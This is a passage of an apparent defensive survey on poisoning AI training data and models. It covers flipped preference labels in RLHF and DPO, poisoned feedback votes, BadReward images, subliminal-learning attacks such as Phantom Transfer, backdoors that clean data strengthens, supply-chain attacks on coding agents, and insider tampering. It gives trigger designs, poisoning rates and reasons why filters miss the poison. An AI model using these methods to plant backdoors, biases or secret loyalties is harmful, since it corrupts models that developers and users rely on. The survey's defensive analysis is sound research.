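Volunteers who contribute directly to a training dataset have the most freedom over what they submit. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small Llama models on an open set of instructions and answers. They had added questions in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers. With 1% of the examples poisoned, or about 40 added to 4,000 clean ones, a one-billion-parameter model became markedly more toxic when a question was in that dialect. Its answers to the same questions in Standard American English changed comparatively little. A maintainer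 who read the examples would probably have noticed the poisoned ones, because their answers were openly offensive.

Product users give feedback mostly by voting. In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 76% of 526 respondents had given a thumbs up or down, while 29% had written comments. Coding assistants can also learn from which suggestions programmers accept, and *FDI* (2024) points out that malicious users can easily manipulate this feedback.

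### From a label to a model's behaviour

InstructGPT's developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns from annotators' comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose annotators compare a short answer with a long one 100 times, and the short one wins 80 times. The best-fitting gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39 in favour of the short answer. If an attacker flips 10 of those wins, the gap shrinks to 0.85. If they flip 40, the long answer leads by 0.41.

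When the main model trains on the reward model's scores, the flipped labels make it write longer answers, even though nobody added text to the corpus. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits the change. The flipped labels also affect answers to prompts that no annotator saw, because the reward model scores those answers too.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so flipping a label makes training favor the answer that was originally rejected. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes the effect of one flip in a simplified version of DPO, where a model scores each answer by adding up weighted features. Each flip shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) by a fixed amount, regardless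 of the model's current weights. The attacker then needs the fewest flips whose shifts add up to the desired change, much like finding the fewest coins that make up an exact sum. A target further from what the clean data supports requires more flips, and some targets cannot be reached.

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on real human comparisons, with attacks that flipped 7 of 50 labels or 10 of 401. In the smaller test, both methods found the right seven labels, and the resulting model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. However, the team built each target from a set of flips they already knew would reach it. The results show that an attacker can find the right labels quickly. They don't show that a few flips could produce any behaviour the attacker wants, least of all in a large language model.

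### Experiments with flipped labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, ran an early test of this kind on a full RLHF pipeline. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 330,000 comparisons that annotators had labelled for harmlessness. The attacker wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token. Using a method they called RankPoison, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer and the flip would barely affect how the reward model judged safety.

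The model poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73% of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 tokens to 86. Flipping the same number of labels at random, among pairs whose longer answer had lost, produced longer answers to only 57% of prompts. It also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. Careful selection made the attack stronger and less conspicuous, but it required access to the whole dataset and a reward model trained on clean labels. Annotators who favoured long answers would get results closer to those of random flipping, and together they would have to flip about 16,500 labels.

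Annotators can also plant backdoors if they write prompts as well as rank answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker adds a trigger to a prompt that asks for something harmful, then ranks the most harmful answer first. Wang and colleagues objected that annotators can usually change only the rankings, so they used a common opening word as the trigger and reversed rankings only for questions that already contained it. The model then gave longer answers to 70% of questions with that word and 54% of those without.

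*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) extended the evidence to 22 models and eight scenarios. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and some backdoors responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) later adapted the procedure, poisoning 10% of the pairs. The models learned to assign higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers, but this carried over only partially to what they wrote in response to new prompts. Testing only how a model chooses between two answers can therefore overstate the danger.

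Most of these experiments poison one stage of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two. They planted a backdoor in fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, then flipped labels in the preference data on prompts with the same trigger. These are their results for DPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

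| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference labels flipped | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages refer to two different datasets, so the paper shouldn't add them into one budget. 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples is only about 22. With those 22 in place, an attacker needed half as many flipped labels to reach 100%.

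When Sanderson and colleagues used a separate reward model instead of DPO, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples or flipping 5% of the labels had almost no effect alone. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. A defender who tests each dataset separately could approve both, so testing has to include the model produced by the final training stage.

Developers increasingly train models on answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass a set of tests. The result of the check replaces the reward model's score. Sanderson and colleagues explain that this prevents attackers from poisoning preference labels, because no outsider supplies any. The algorithm they discuss, GRPO, does not itself provide this protection, since developers can also run it with a reward model trained on human choices. Automatic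 checking also doesn't work for tone, taste or harm, where no program can determine the right answer, and it doesn't protect earlier fine-tuning data.

### Poisoned images with honest labels

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, attacked image generators through such a reward model. In their attack, BadReward, a contributor submits a good image and a poor one for comparison. The good one carries faint changes that people don't notice but that make the software reading the image detect something else, such as eyeglasses. Honest annotators choose the good image because it looks better, and the reward model learns to favour eyeglasses.

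The team poisoned about 900 of 44,900 human comparisons (2%) and tried six associations on two versions of Stable Diffusion. One association linked old age to eyeglasses. On the older version, trained with DPO, the share of relevant images with eyeglasses rose from 27% to 97%, the highest rate in any test. The lowest rate was 2%, for an attempt to make one generator draw cats in an anime style. That generator rarely drew such cats before the attack, so training had little to reinforce. The attacker also has to know which image-reading software the developer uses, although many developers use public versions.

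To find out whether such an attack is realistic, Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023. None reported using human preferences this way before May 2025, but all five with public technical reports since August 2025 did. Developers collect comparisons from large crowds, and platforms check workers with known-answer questions and trust scores. Some developers have an AI model make the comparisons instead. Before training, developers may filter the pairs for a clear winner, good text and variety, but these filters would not exclude a pair built to have a clear winner. The survey doesn't show that an attacker could join these crowds, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this.

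### Users who vote on the next model

A chatbot's users can steer what it says and vote on its answers, though they can't write the answers themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who gets a model to state a falsehood some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from this user. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%.

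The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It reverted to accurate statements about the animal, and even with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000 it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after the standard 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is harder to teach a model a new fact than to strengthen a tendency it already partly has.

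Ordinary votes did little to weaken the attack. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, a model trained on 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. The ordinary votes concerned other subjects, so they didn't counteract the poisoned ones.

Users can give harmful feedback without intending an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. The user may have just been pleased to get the answers, but a developer who trained on that praise would still encourage the behaviour.

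Some image services train their next model on the pictures that users select. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied what happens if a competitor hires people to deliberately make bad selections. The model normally drifts towards whatever users like best, but when the hired people take part, the outcome depends on how many of them there are and how their choices correlate with those of other users.

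A small group of saboteurs can affect the result if honest users have only a mild preference. Suppose half of a model's pictures are of kind A and half are of kind B, and honest users choose A 55% of the time. If 10% of users are saboteurs who always choose B, the share of A in the next training set is 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%. Under Wei and Zhang's model of user choice, if users have many pictures to choose from, A would eventually settle at 45% instead of rising towards 100%.

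In an experiment by Wei and Zhang, a small image generator repeatedly produced 50,000 pictures and trained on the 25,000 that a simulated audience preferred. The audience liked aeroplanes best. When Wei and Zhang flipped a carefully chosen 20% of the preference labels, the generator began to produce mostly the least popular subjects, with no obvious loss of image quality. Random flips did less damage, and their effect varied from run to run. Adding real photographs moved the output back towards the original mix of subjects, but not towards what the audience wanted. The experiment had no human users, and it assumed a competitor who knew the audience's tastes.

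### When honest contributors shift the model

An organisation can also change a model by choosing which honest raters judge which items. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) describes a scheduler who wants strict ratings and so assigns each rater the topics on which they have been strict in the past. Everyone still rates truthfully and does the same amount of work, and every item gets the same number of raters from each demographic group.

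The team simulated this by selecting from ratings that people had already made. In one test, 104 people had judged whether a chatbot's responses were safe, and each contributed three ratings to the training data. The trained model flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe when the scheduler aimed for strictness, compared with 16% under neutral assignments. With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In a test on videos of road hazards, steering moved the average score by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction.

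To steer a model, the scheduler needs records of how each person rated particular kinds of item. When Liu and colleagues shuffled which past item each rating belonged to, the steering stopped working. A developer can therefore make steering harder by withholding individual rating histories from whoever assigns the work. A developer can also fix some assignments in advance by a public rule. On the road videos, fixing half of the assignments reduced the gap between the models steered up and down from 7.0 points to 2.8, with no loss of ratings. The scheduler then has less freedom to match people to items they know about.

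In the chatbot tests, models trained under different neutral assignments disagreed on 0.2% to 13% of decisions, depending on the design. A difference between two batches of labels is therefore weak evidence that someone interfered.

Individual raters are also inconsistent. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences, describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, 16.7% of the pairs of scores that one person gave to equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

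Dropping the least consistent raters, the obvious remedy, can shift the results. The more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered data would train a better reward model. Consistency is also a poor test for malice, since an attacker who always favours the same company would pass it.

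### Choosing controls for contributors

**Repeated labelling** means asking several people about the same item and taking the majority answer. If 10% of annotators work together and the developer assigns images at random, they will form a majority on only 2.8% of images with three labels each. Collecting three labels for each of the 6,000 diagnoses in the chest-image example would require 12,000 extra labels. An honest view held by 10% of annotators would also prevail on only 2.8% of items. Outvoting the minority is acceptable for a diagnosis, where the minority is usually mistaken, but not for a question such as whether a joke is offensive. For such questions, the developer should keep every individual label instead of only the majority answer.

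**Known-answer questions** are items that an expert has already labelled, mixed in with the rest. They take up expert time and part of the labelling budget, and they mainly catch carelessness. An annotator who deliberately mislabels 5% of images would get one or two out of 30 such questions wrong, about as many as a tired but honest annotator. BadReward passes these checks completely because it doesn't use false labels. Matters of opinion have no expert answer, so whoever writes the answer key decides which views count as errors. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small number of items instead, which at least measures how stable people's answers are.

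**Caps on each contributor** make sense because the number of poisoned votes seems to matter more than their share. With a limit of five votes per account, the attacker in the financial-news test would have needed 20 accounts. But caps also discard data from the most active contributors. In a language with few users, a handful of people may supply most of the feedback, so a cap would reduce that language's influence on the model. Limiting votes on near-identical prompts would discard less data, because an attack on one claim requires many votes about it, while ordinary heavy users ask about many things.

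**Checks for fake accounts** stop an attacker from getting round a per-account cap by registering again. A developer can ask for a phone number, payment details or an identity document, but each of these excludes some honest people, including those who share a phone or don't want their name attached to opinions on politics or sex. Software that looks for accounts voting alike can also flag honest people, because members of a community who agree can look like one person with many accounts.

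Filters that remove unusual data take little compute but can discard a lot of good data. Duan and colleagues tried six on their poisoned images. At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of clean pairs, the best filter caught 23.8% of the poisoned ones. On their dataset, that would discard roughly 2,200 good pairs to remove about 210 bad ones. Wei and Zhang add that such filters can delete the real preferences of minority groups. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels don't delete data, but most of those listed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) address random errors rather than errors chosen by an attacker.

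For the chest images, the team can check annotators with little extra work by assigning images at random and comparing each annotator's diagnoses for women and men. Suppose an annotator labels 600 images, half of them of women, and marks 15 healthy women as ill and 15 ill men as healthy. The annotator would then diagnose illness in about 55% of the women and 45% of the men. Only about one honest annotator in 20 would show a gap of more than 8 points by chance. The radiologist should then re-read that annotator's images before anyone discards the labels.

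## Assessing openly released datasets and models

Whoever publishes a dataset chooses every sample and label, and how often each combination of features occurs, whereas an annotator or a web author controls a small part of a training corpus.

In the chest-image example, 4,000 of the 10,000 images come from an open dataset. If sex and diagnosis are independent in that dataset too, it has 1,000 images each of ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. The publisher could instead release 2,000 images of ill women and 2,000 of healthy men. Half the dataset's images would still show women and half would have a positive diagnosis, but in the full corpus 70% of the women would be ill, compared with 30% of the men. An attacker who bought every expired domain behind the web images could add only about ten images of ill women.

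With a large enough archive, the publisher could fill the dataset with only genuine, correctly labeled images, chosen so that sex and disease coincide. A radiologist who re-read every image would find no errors. A table of sex against diagnosis would reveal such a strong correlation, so a careful attacker would use a weaker one.

Open licences also let other people copy a dataset, translate it, sample it or merge it with other datasets. Each new version has its own name and hash, and its description may not list every source. Deleting the original doesn't remove the poisoned content from these versions or from models already trained on it.

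The publisher does not control what else the developer adds to the corpus, or which model trains on it. Both turn out to matter.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

A coding agent is a model that writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer, so a backdoor in one can do more than produce bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine. The Microsoft team calls these supply-chain attacks on post-training, the stages of training after pretraining. The attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's computer first, because the developer brings in the poisoned material.

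An honest publisher may also release a poisoned dataset or model without knowing it. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three entry points for attacks on agents. In the most direct, the attacker adds fine-tuning examples that pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. ServiceNow suggests an attacker could do this by contributing to an open dataset that developers already trust. Developers also train agents on records of what a more capable agent did on live websites. A hostile page can make the more capable agent follow the attacker's instructions during the recording, and the agent trained on those records then learns the same actions.

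A model can carry a backdoor even if all its training data was clean, so a truthful description of that data doesn't rule one out. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that backdoors a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can spot such edits. Backdoors that a model learned from data may be harder to find this way, since ordinary training changes many weights at once.

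Some developers use a downloaded model only to generate training data for another model. A backdoor may stay hidden during this step if nobody enters the trigger, although the Virus Infection Attack is designed to carry poisoned content into the generated data. A general bias, however, can affect everything the model generates.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher is a model that generates training data, and a student is a model that trains on it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one case, a student trained on a teacher's number sequences came to prefer owls, as the teacher did.

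*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) mentions one proposed explanation. The probabilities of different words are linked inside a model, so training that makes certain numbers more likely may also make "owl" more likely. These links would depend on the base model that teacher and student share. When researchers trained Qwen, a Chinese model, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. An attacker who published such numbers would have to guess the victim's base model, and few developers would train a chatbot on lists of numbers anyway.

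Ordinary prose may not have the same limit. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, rely on an approximation from earlier work:

log p(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨ψ(s), φ(p, r)⟩

The left side is the log-probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under a standing instruction s, such as an instruction to treat a stereotype as fact. On the right, ψ(s) is a list of numbers representing the instruction, and φ(p, r) is a list representing the prompt and response. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. φ(p, r) is roughly the same across model families, so a response that leans slightly towards s in one family should lean the same way in another.

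A bias can be too small for a reviewer to notice in any single response but large across the whole dataset. Suppose each of 3,700 stories is 1% more likely under a biased instruction than under a neutral one. The full set is then 1.01^3,700 times as likely under the biased instruction, or about 10^16 times. Fine-tuning can also accumulate these small differences.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues used subliminal learning to poison a dataset that a developer might really use. They started from Alpaca, an open set of 52,000 instructions and answers. A teacher model, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote new answers that were short and favorable to one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team then discarded every answer that contained a word associated with the target or that GPT-5.1-mini rated as even slightly favorable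 to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a chatbot to be brief.

Researchers fine-tuned four student models and asked each one to name its favorite thing in the target's category, using 50 versions of the question. The poisoned students often named the target, even when their teacher came from another company, while students trained on similar answers from a neutral teacher almost never did. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher only when the target was Stalin, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the persona.

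The team tested 11 defenses on the data, including a control that removed a random 10% of samples. The table shows how often two student models named the target after training on Gemma's answers. The "informed judge" was GPT-5.1-mini with a full description of the attack and its target. The same model rewrote every answer for the paraphrase defense.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrase | GPT-4.1 mini, control | GPT-4.1 mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrase |
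|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered seven of the eight figures and more than halved three of those for GPT-4.1 mini, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the reductions marginal. With only 50 questions per figure, though, differences of about 10 points could easily be due to chance. A defender is also unlikely to accept a model that still names the attacker's choice a quarter of the time.

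The judges and a check for unusual word frequencies removed less than 6% of the poisoned samples, roughly the share of clean samples they removed by mistake. The same tools had caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor dataset. Four methods that look for clusters or outliers among numerical representations of the text also failed. The team then trained a classifier on samples of this poison, which no real defender would have. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack, but GPT-4.1 mini still named the other three targets 34% to 56% of the time.

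The attackers had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove whatever it could recognise, which makes the informed judge's failure less surprising. A different or stronger judge might do better. The paraphrasing result is more worrying because it suggests that the preference doesn't depend on exact wording. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could find a pattern.

Audits of the finished model had mixed results. Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another over many turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions about the model's preferences worked better. A judge found something wrong in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. The team then built a version in which the preference appears mainly when the user mentions a certain topic, and direct questions worked much less well on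 it.

The attack has limits that help a defender. In the main tests, the attacker had written every answer in the fine-tuning set. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned answers. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The attack also transmitted the preference far better through open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, than through requests with only a few reasonable answers.

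The strength of the effect is also hard to predict. When the team trained three more students on Gemma's answers, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Google's Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. An attacker can probably shift some preference in some model, but can't count on a particular result.

### Stereotypes in harmless-looking stories and code

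Cho and colleagues used similar methods to plant stereotypes about social groups, which are closer to the shifted associations that Mohus and colleagues study. They first fine-tuned a teacher model on bad advice about an unrelated subject to weaken its safety training. Then they instructed it to treat a stereotype as fact while writing stories or code. Filters removed any text that mentioned the group, even indirectly. For the stories, the student models trained on at most 3,700 examples.

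The team measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. One asks who would make the more effective leader, in a context that gives no grounds for choosing. The right answer to every question is "unknown". The score is

bias = β × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where β runs from −1 to 1 and shows how strongly the wrong answers favor the stereotype. If a model wrongly picks a group in 40% of questions and always picks the stereotyped one, it scores 40. If its wrong answers point equally in both directions, it scores 0.

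These are the average increases over four stereotypes, about Muslims, poor people, Black people and men:

| Student | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

The largest single increase was 46.3 points, for Llama on the stereotype that Muslims are dangerous. Code contained less bias than stories, which is consistent with Phantom Transfer, where open-ended tasks gave the teacher model more freedom in how it responded.

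These figures probably overstate the effect of the planted stereotypes. For most of them, Cho and colleagues report the highest score a student reached at any point in training, and a developer might not stop training at that point. They also compare each student with the original model rather than with a student whose teacher was equally misaligned but had no stereotype to follow, so some of the increase could come from the teacher's weakened safety training. Each teacher came from the same family as its student, so the results show that three model families are vulnerable, but not that a bias passes from one family to another. Phantom Transfer is better evidence for that.

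The planted stereotype and the measured one could also differ. For example, the instruction about Black people concerned athletic ability, but the team's example question for that category is about who committed a crime. If the bias spreads from one stereotype to others about the same group, testing only for the planted claim could miss much of the damage. A defender should ask about a group in several unrelated contexts.

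### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing an untrusted dataset with plenty of trusted data can strengthen the effect of the bad data. Developers often mix datasets this way because they expect it to weaken that effect.

In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers containing no German. Every request for these lists contained the same first name, which served as the trigger. A student model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher wrote without the German instruction, in response to requests containing other names or no name. A student fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a user mentioned the trigger name, and never otherwise.

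Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because a student trained on the poisoned lists for just as many steps still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate reached at most 4%. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and absent when all of them were.

The likely reason is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each one contains both the trigger name and a request for numbers, so training can link the German to the request instead of the name. That link has no effect in normal conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean examples contain the same request without any German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

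strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve the same task. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%. These figures closely match the experiment, but that doesn't prove the model is right, since the team chose the constants for illustration. The model also can't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough for another student, Gemma 3 4B, without clean data.

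The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. The team fine-tuned a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label, "7", along with correctly labeled digits of other classes. After training with 500 patched digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of the other digits as "7" when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of other correctly labeled digits lowered it to 6.2%.

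Mixing in clean data also strengthened a backdoor that made a language model give harmful answers, but the effect was smaller. A student model trained only on examples of cheating on tasks, all with a prompt that encouraged cheating, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the examples were clean. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the original model's.

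This happens only if the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack. When the team removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine settings tested. The student also needed about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. When the team replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data from Alpaca, the rate fell to zero. The team mostly fine-tuned small language models, so the result may not apply to pretraining or to much larger models.

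In other studies, dilution either helped or had no effect. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which subliminal learning nearly stopped once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Phantom Transfer also weakened as the poisoned share fell, but in the 250-document result, the amount of clean data made no difference. An association or preference that needs no trigger seems easier to dilute than a backdoor, but a developer usually doesn't know which a suspect dataset might contain.

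If a developer has reason to distrust a dataset, leaving it out is therefore safer than diluting it with similar trusted data, because the backdoor may depend on the trusted data to work. Inspection is still worth doing because it catches obvious attacks, such as the toxic answers that Abbas and colleagues planted. But a dataset that passes may still be poisoned, and reading more samples won't help much if the poison lies in the proportions or in faint regularities of style.

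### Controls on releases

**Fixed versions** let a developer record the hash of a reviewed release and reject anything that doesn't match. If the software checks the files, neither the publisher nor someone who has stolen the publisher's password can replace the content after the review. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, which requested a specific, reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the files they received matched it. AIR Security disclosed the flaw in September 2026. A developer who stays with one version also needs a way to hear about later warnings and corrections.

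**Signatures** identify the credentials used to publish a file, but they don't show that its content is sound. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers behind the Miasma worm hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious software packages with valid signatures. The first wave, on June 1, affected 32 packages. After an incident, signatures still help developers find every file that came from a compromised account.

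**Publisher checks** establish whether a real organisation with a reputation to lose stands behind a release, but not whether its accounts are secure. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI, a public software repository, contained code that stole login credentials. These three incidents involved software rather than training data, but developers also download datasets and models from public repositories, where the same weaknesses could apply.

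For synthetic data, the developer should also ask which model generated it, what instructions that model was given, and what the publisher filtered out. The publisher could lie, though, and the developer may have no way to tell from the data. If only the questions or instructions in the dataset are valuable, the developer can discard the answers and generate new ones with a trusted model. Unlike paraphrasing, this does not start from the suspect answers, so it should remove more of the teacher's influence. However, it takes more computing time and doesn't remove a trigger from the questions.

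**Trial training** means training a small model on the data and testing what it has learned. It can reveal effects that no one could see in individual samples, but the setup matters a great deal:

- The trial should use the planned mixture of data. In the German experiment, a trial on the poisoned lists alone would have found nothing.
- The small model should come from the same family as the final one, because some traits pass only between models with a common base.
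- A second trial without the suspect dataset is needed for comparison. Otherwise the developer can't tell which effects came from it.

Even a well-designed trial can miss an attack. Phantom Transfer affected more of its targets in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 4 billion, so a trial on a small model may understate the effect. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoors are inherently hard to detect. The tester would have to guess the trigger or something close to it. A developer who tests a downloaded model before using it faces the same problem.

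For the chest images, the team could train one small generator on the whole corpus and another without the open dataset, then compare how often each produces ill women and ill men. This would probably reveal a large shift in the relationship between sex and diagnosis, but the team would miss a link between diagnosis and scanner type unless they also counted scanner types.

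## Assessing insiders and intruders

Once a developer has downloaded a dataset and recorded its hash, the publisher can no longer change it, and an attacker needs access to the developer's own systems. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that insiders can poison a training set without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. Their work, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors.

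### What access adds

Anyone who can read the developer's filters can test poisoned data against them before adding it, while outsiders mostly have to guess what will pass. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call outside attacks on pretraining data "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the poison survives filtering or has the intended effect. An insider may also know the proportion of each source in the corpus, which can determine whether an attack works. For example, the model that Clarke and colleagues trained on poisoned number lists did not answer in German until they added clean lists.

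Being able to add data after the filters gives an attacker an even greater advantage. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 in the finished corpus. An outsider would have to get about 250,000 poisoned documents to the filter, but an insider who can write to the filtered data needs to add only 250. An insider could also weaken the filter, for instance by tampering with its training examples, and so let other people's poisoned documents through.

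The power to alter existing records matters most for shifted associations. In the chest-image corpus, half of the women and half of the men are ill. Suppose an attacker wants 60% of the women and 40% of the men to be ill, without changing the overall share of women or of ill patients. An attacker who can only add images must add 1,250 ill women and 1,250 healthy men, which makes the corpus a quarter larger. An engineer with access to the shared folder can get the same result without changing the corpus's size, by relabeling 500 healthy women as ill and 500 ill men as healthy.

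| Target | From outside | With inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Publish content and hope the developer collects it | Add or alter data after filtering |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Submit one's own examples, labels or ratings | Edit anybody's examples, labels or ratings |
| Synthetic data | Taint the generator or its sources before the developer gets them | Change the generator's inputs, settings or output |
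| Finished model | Publish a tainted model | Replace the developer's model with a poisoned copy |

Banerjee and Aarne overstate their case when they argue that attacks on fine-tuning and preference data require inside access because developers keep most of this data private. They concede in a footnote that users can influence a model through ratings, and paid annotators are another exception. They also think developers probably check this data less carefully than web data, which is plausible, but they cite no measurements.

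Their most serious long-term concern is a secret loyalty, where a model works for an attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. They doubt that poisoning pretraining data is precise enough to create one, so an attacker who wants one would have more reason to seek access to the later stages of training. This is a concern about future models, and a defender can give it less weight than backdoors, which researchers have produced many times.

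### Who can reach the data

| Who | What they can usually change | Why they are hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Stored data, filters and the data mixture | Changing data is part of their job |
| Contractors | The datasets they were hired to work on | Their accounts may outlast the contract |
| Data suppliers | Their own files, until delivery | The developer rarely sees how they made the data |
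| Outsiders with stolen credentials | Whatever the account's owner can change | The logs show the owner's name |
| AI agents | Whatever their account allows | They make many changes quickly, sometimes under an employee's login |

Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the training data directly and their work attracts less attention. Working at an AI company doesn't by itself make someone an insider in this sense. The organisers of Poison Fountain say they work at AI companies, but they carry out their attack through public websites.

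A developer that rents computing also has to consider the hosting company's staff and anyone who breaks into the company's platform. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz used configuration mistakes to reach customers' private material on two AI platforms, SAP's and Hugging Face's. An attacker with the same access could have started altering customers' models.

### Cases on record

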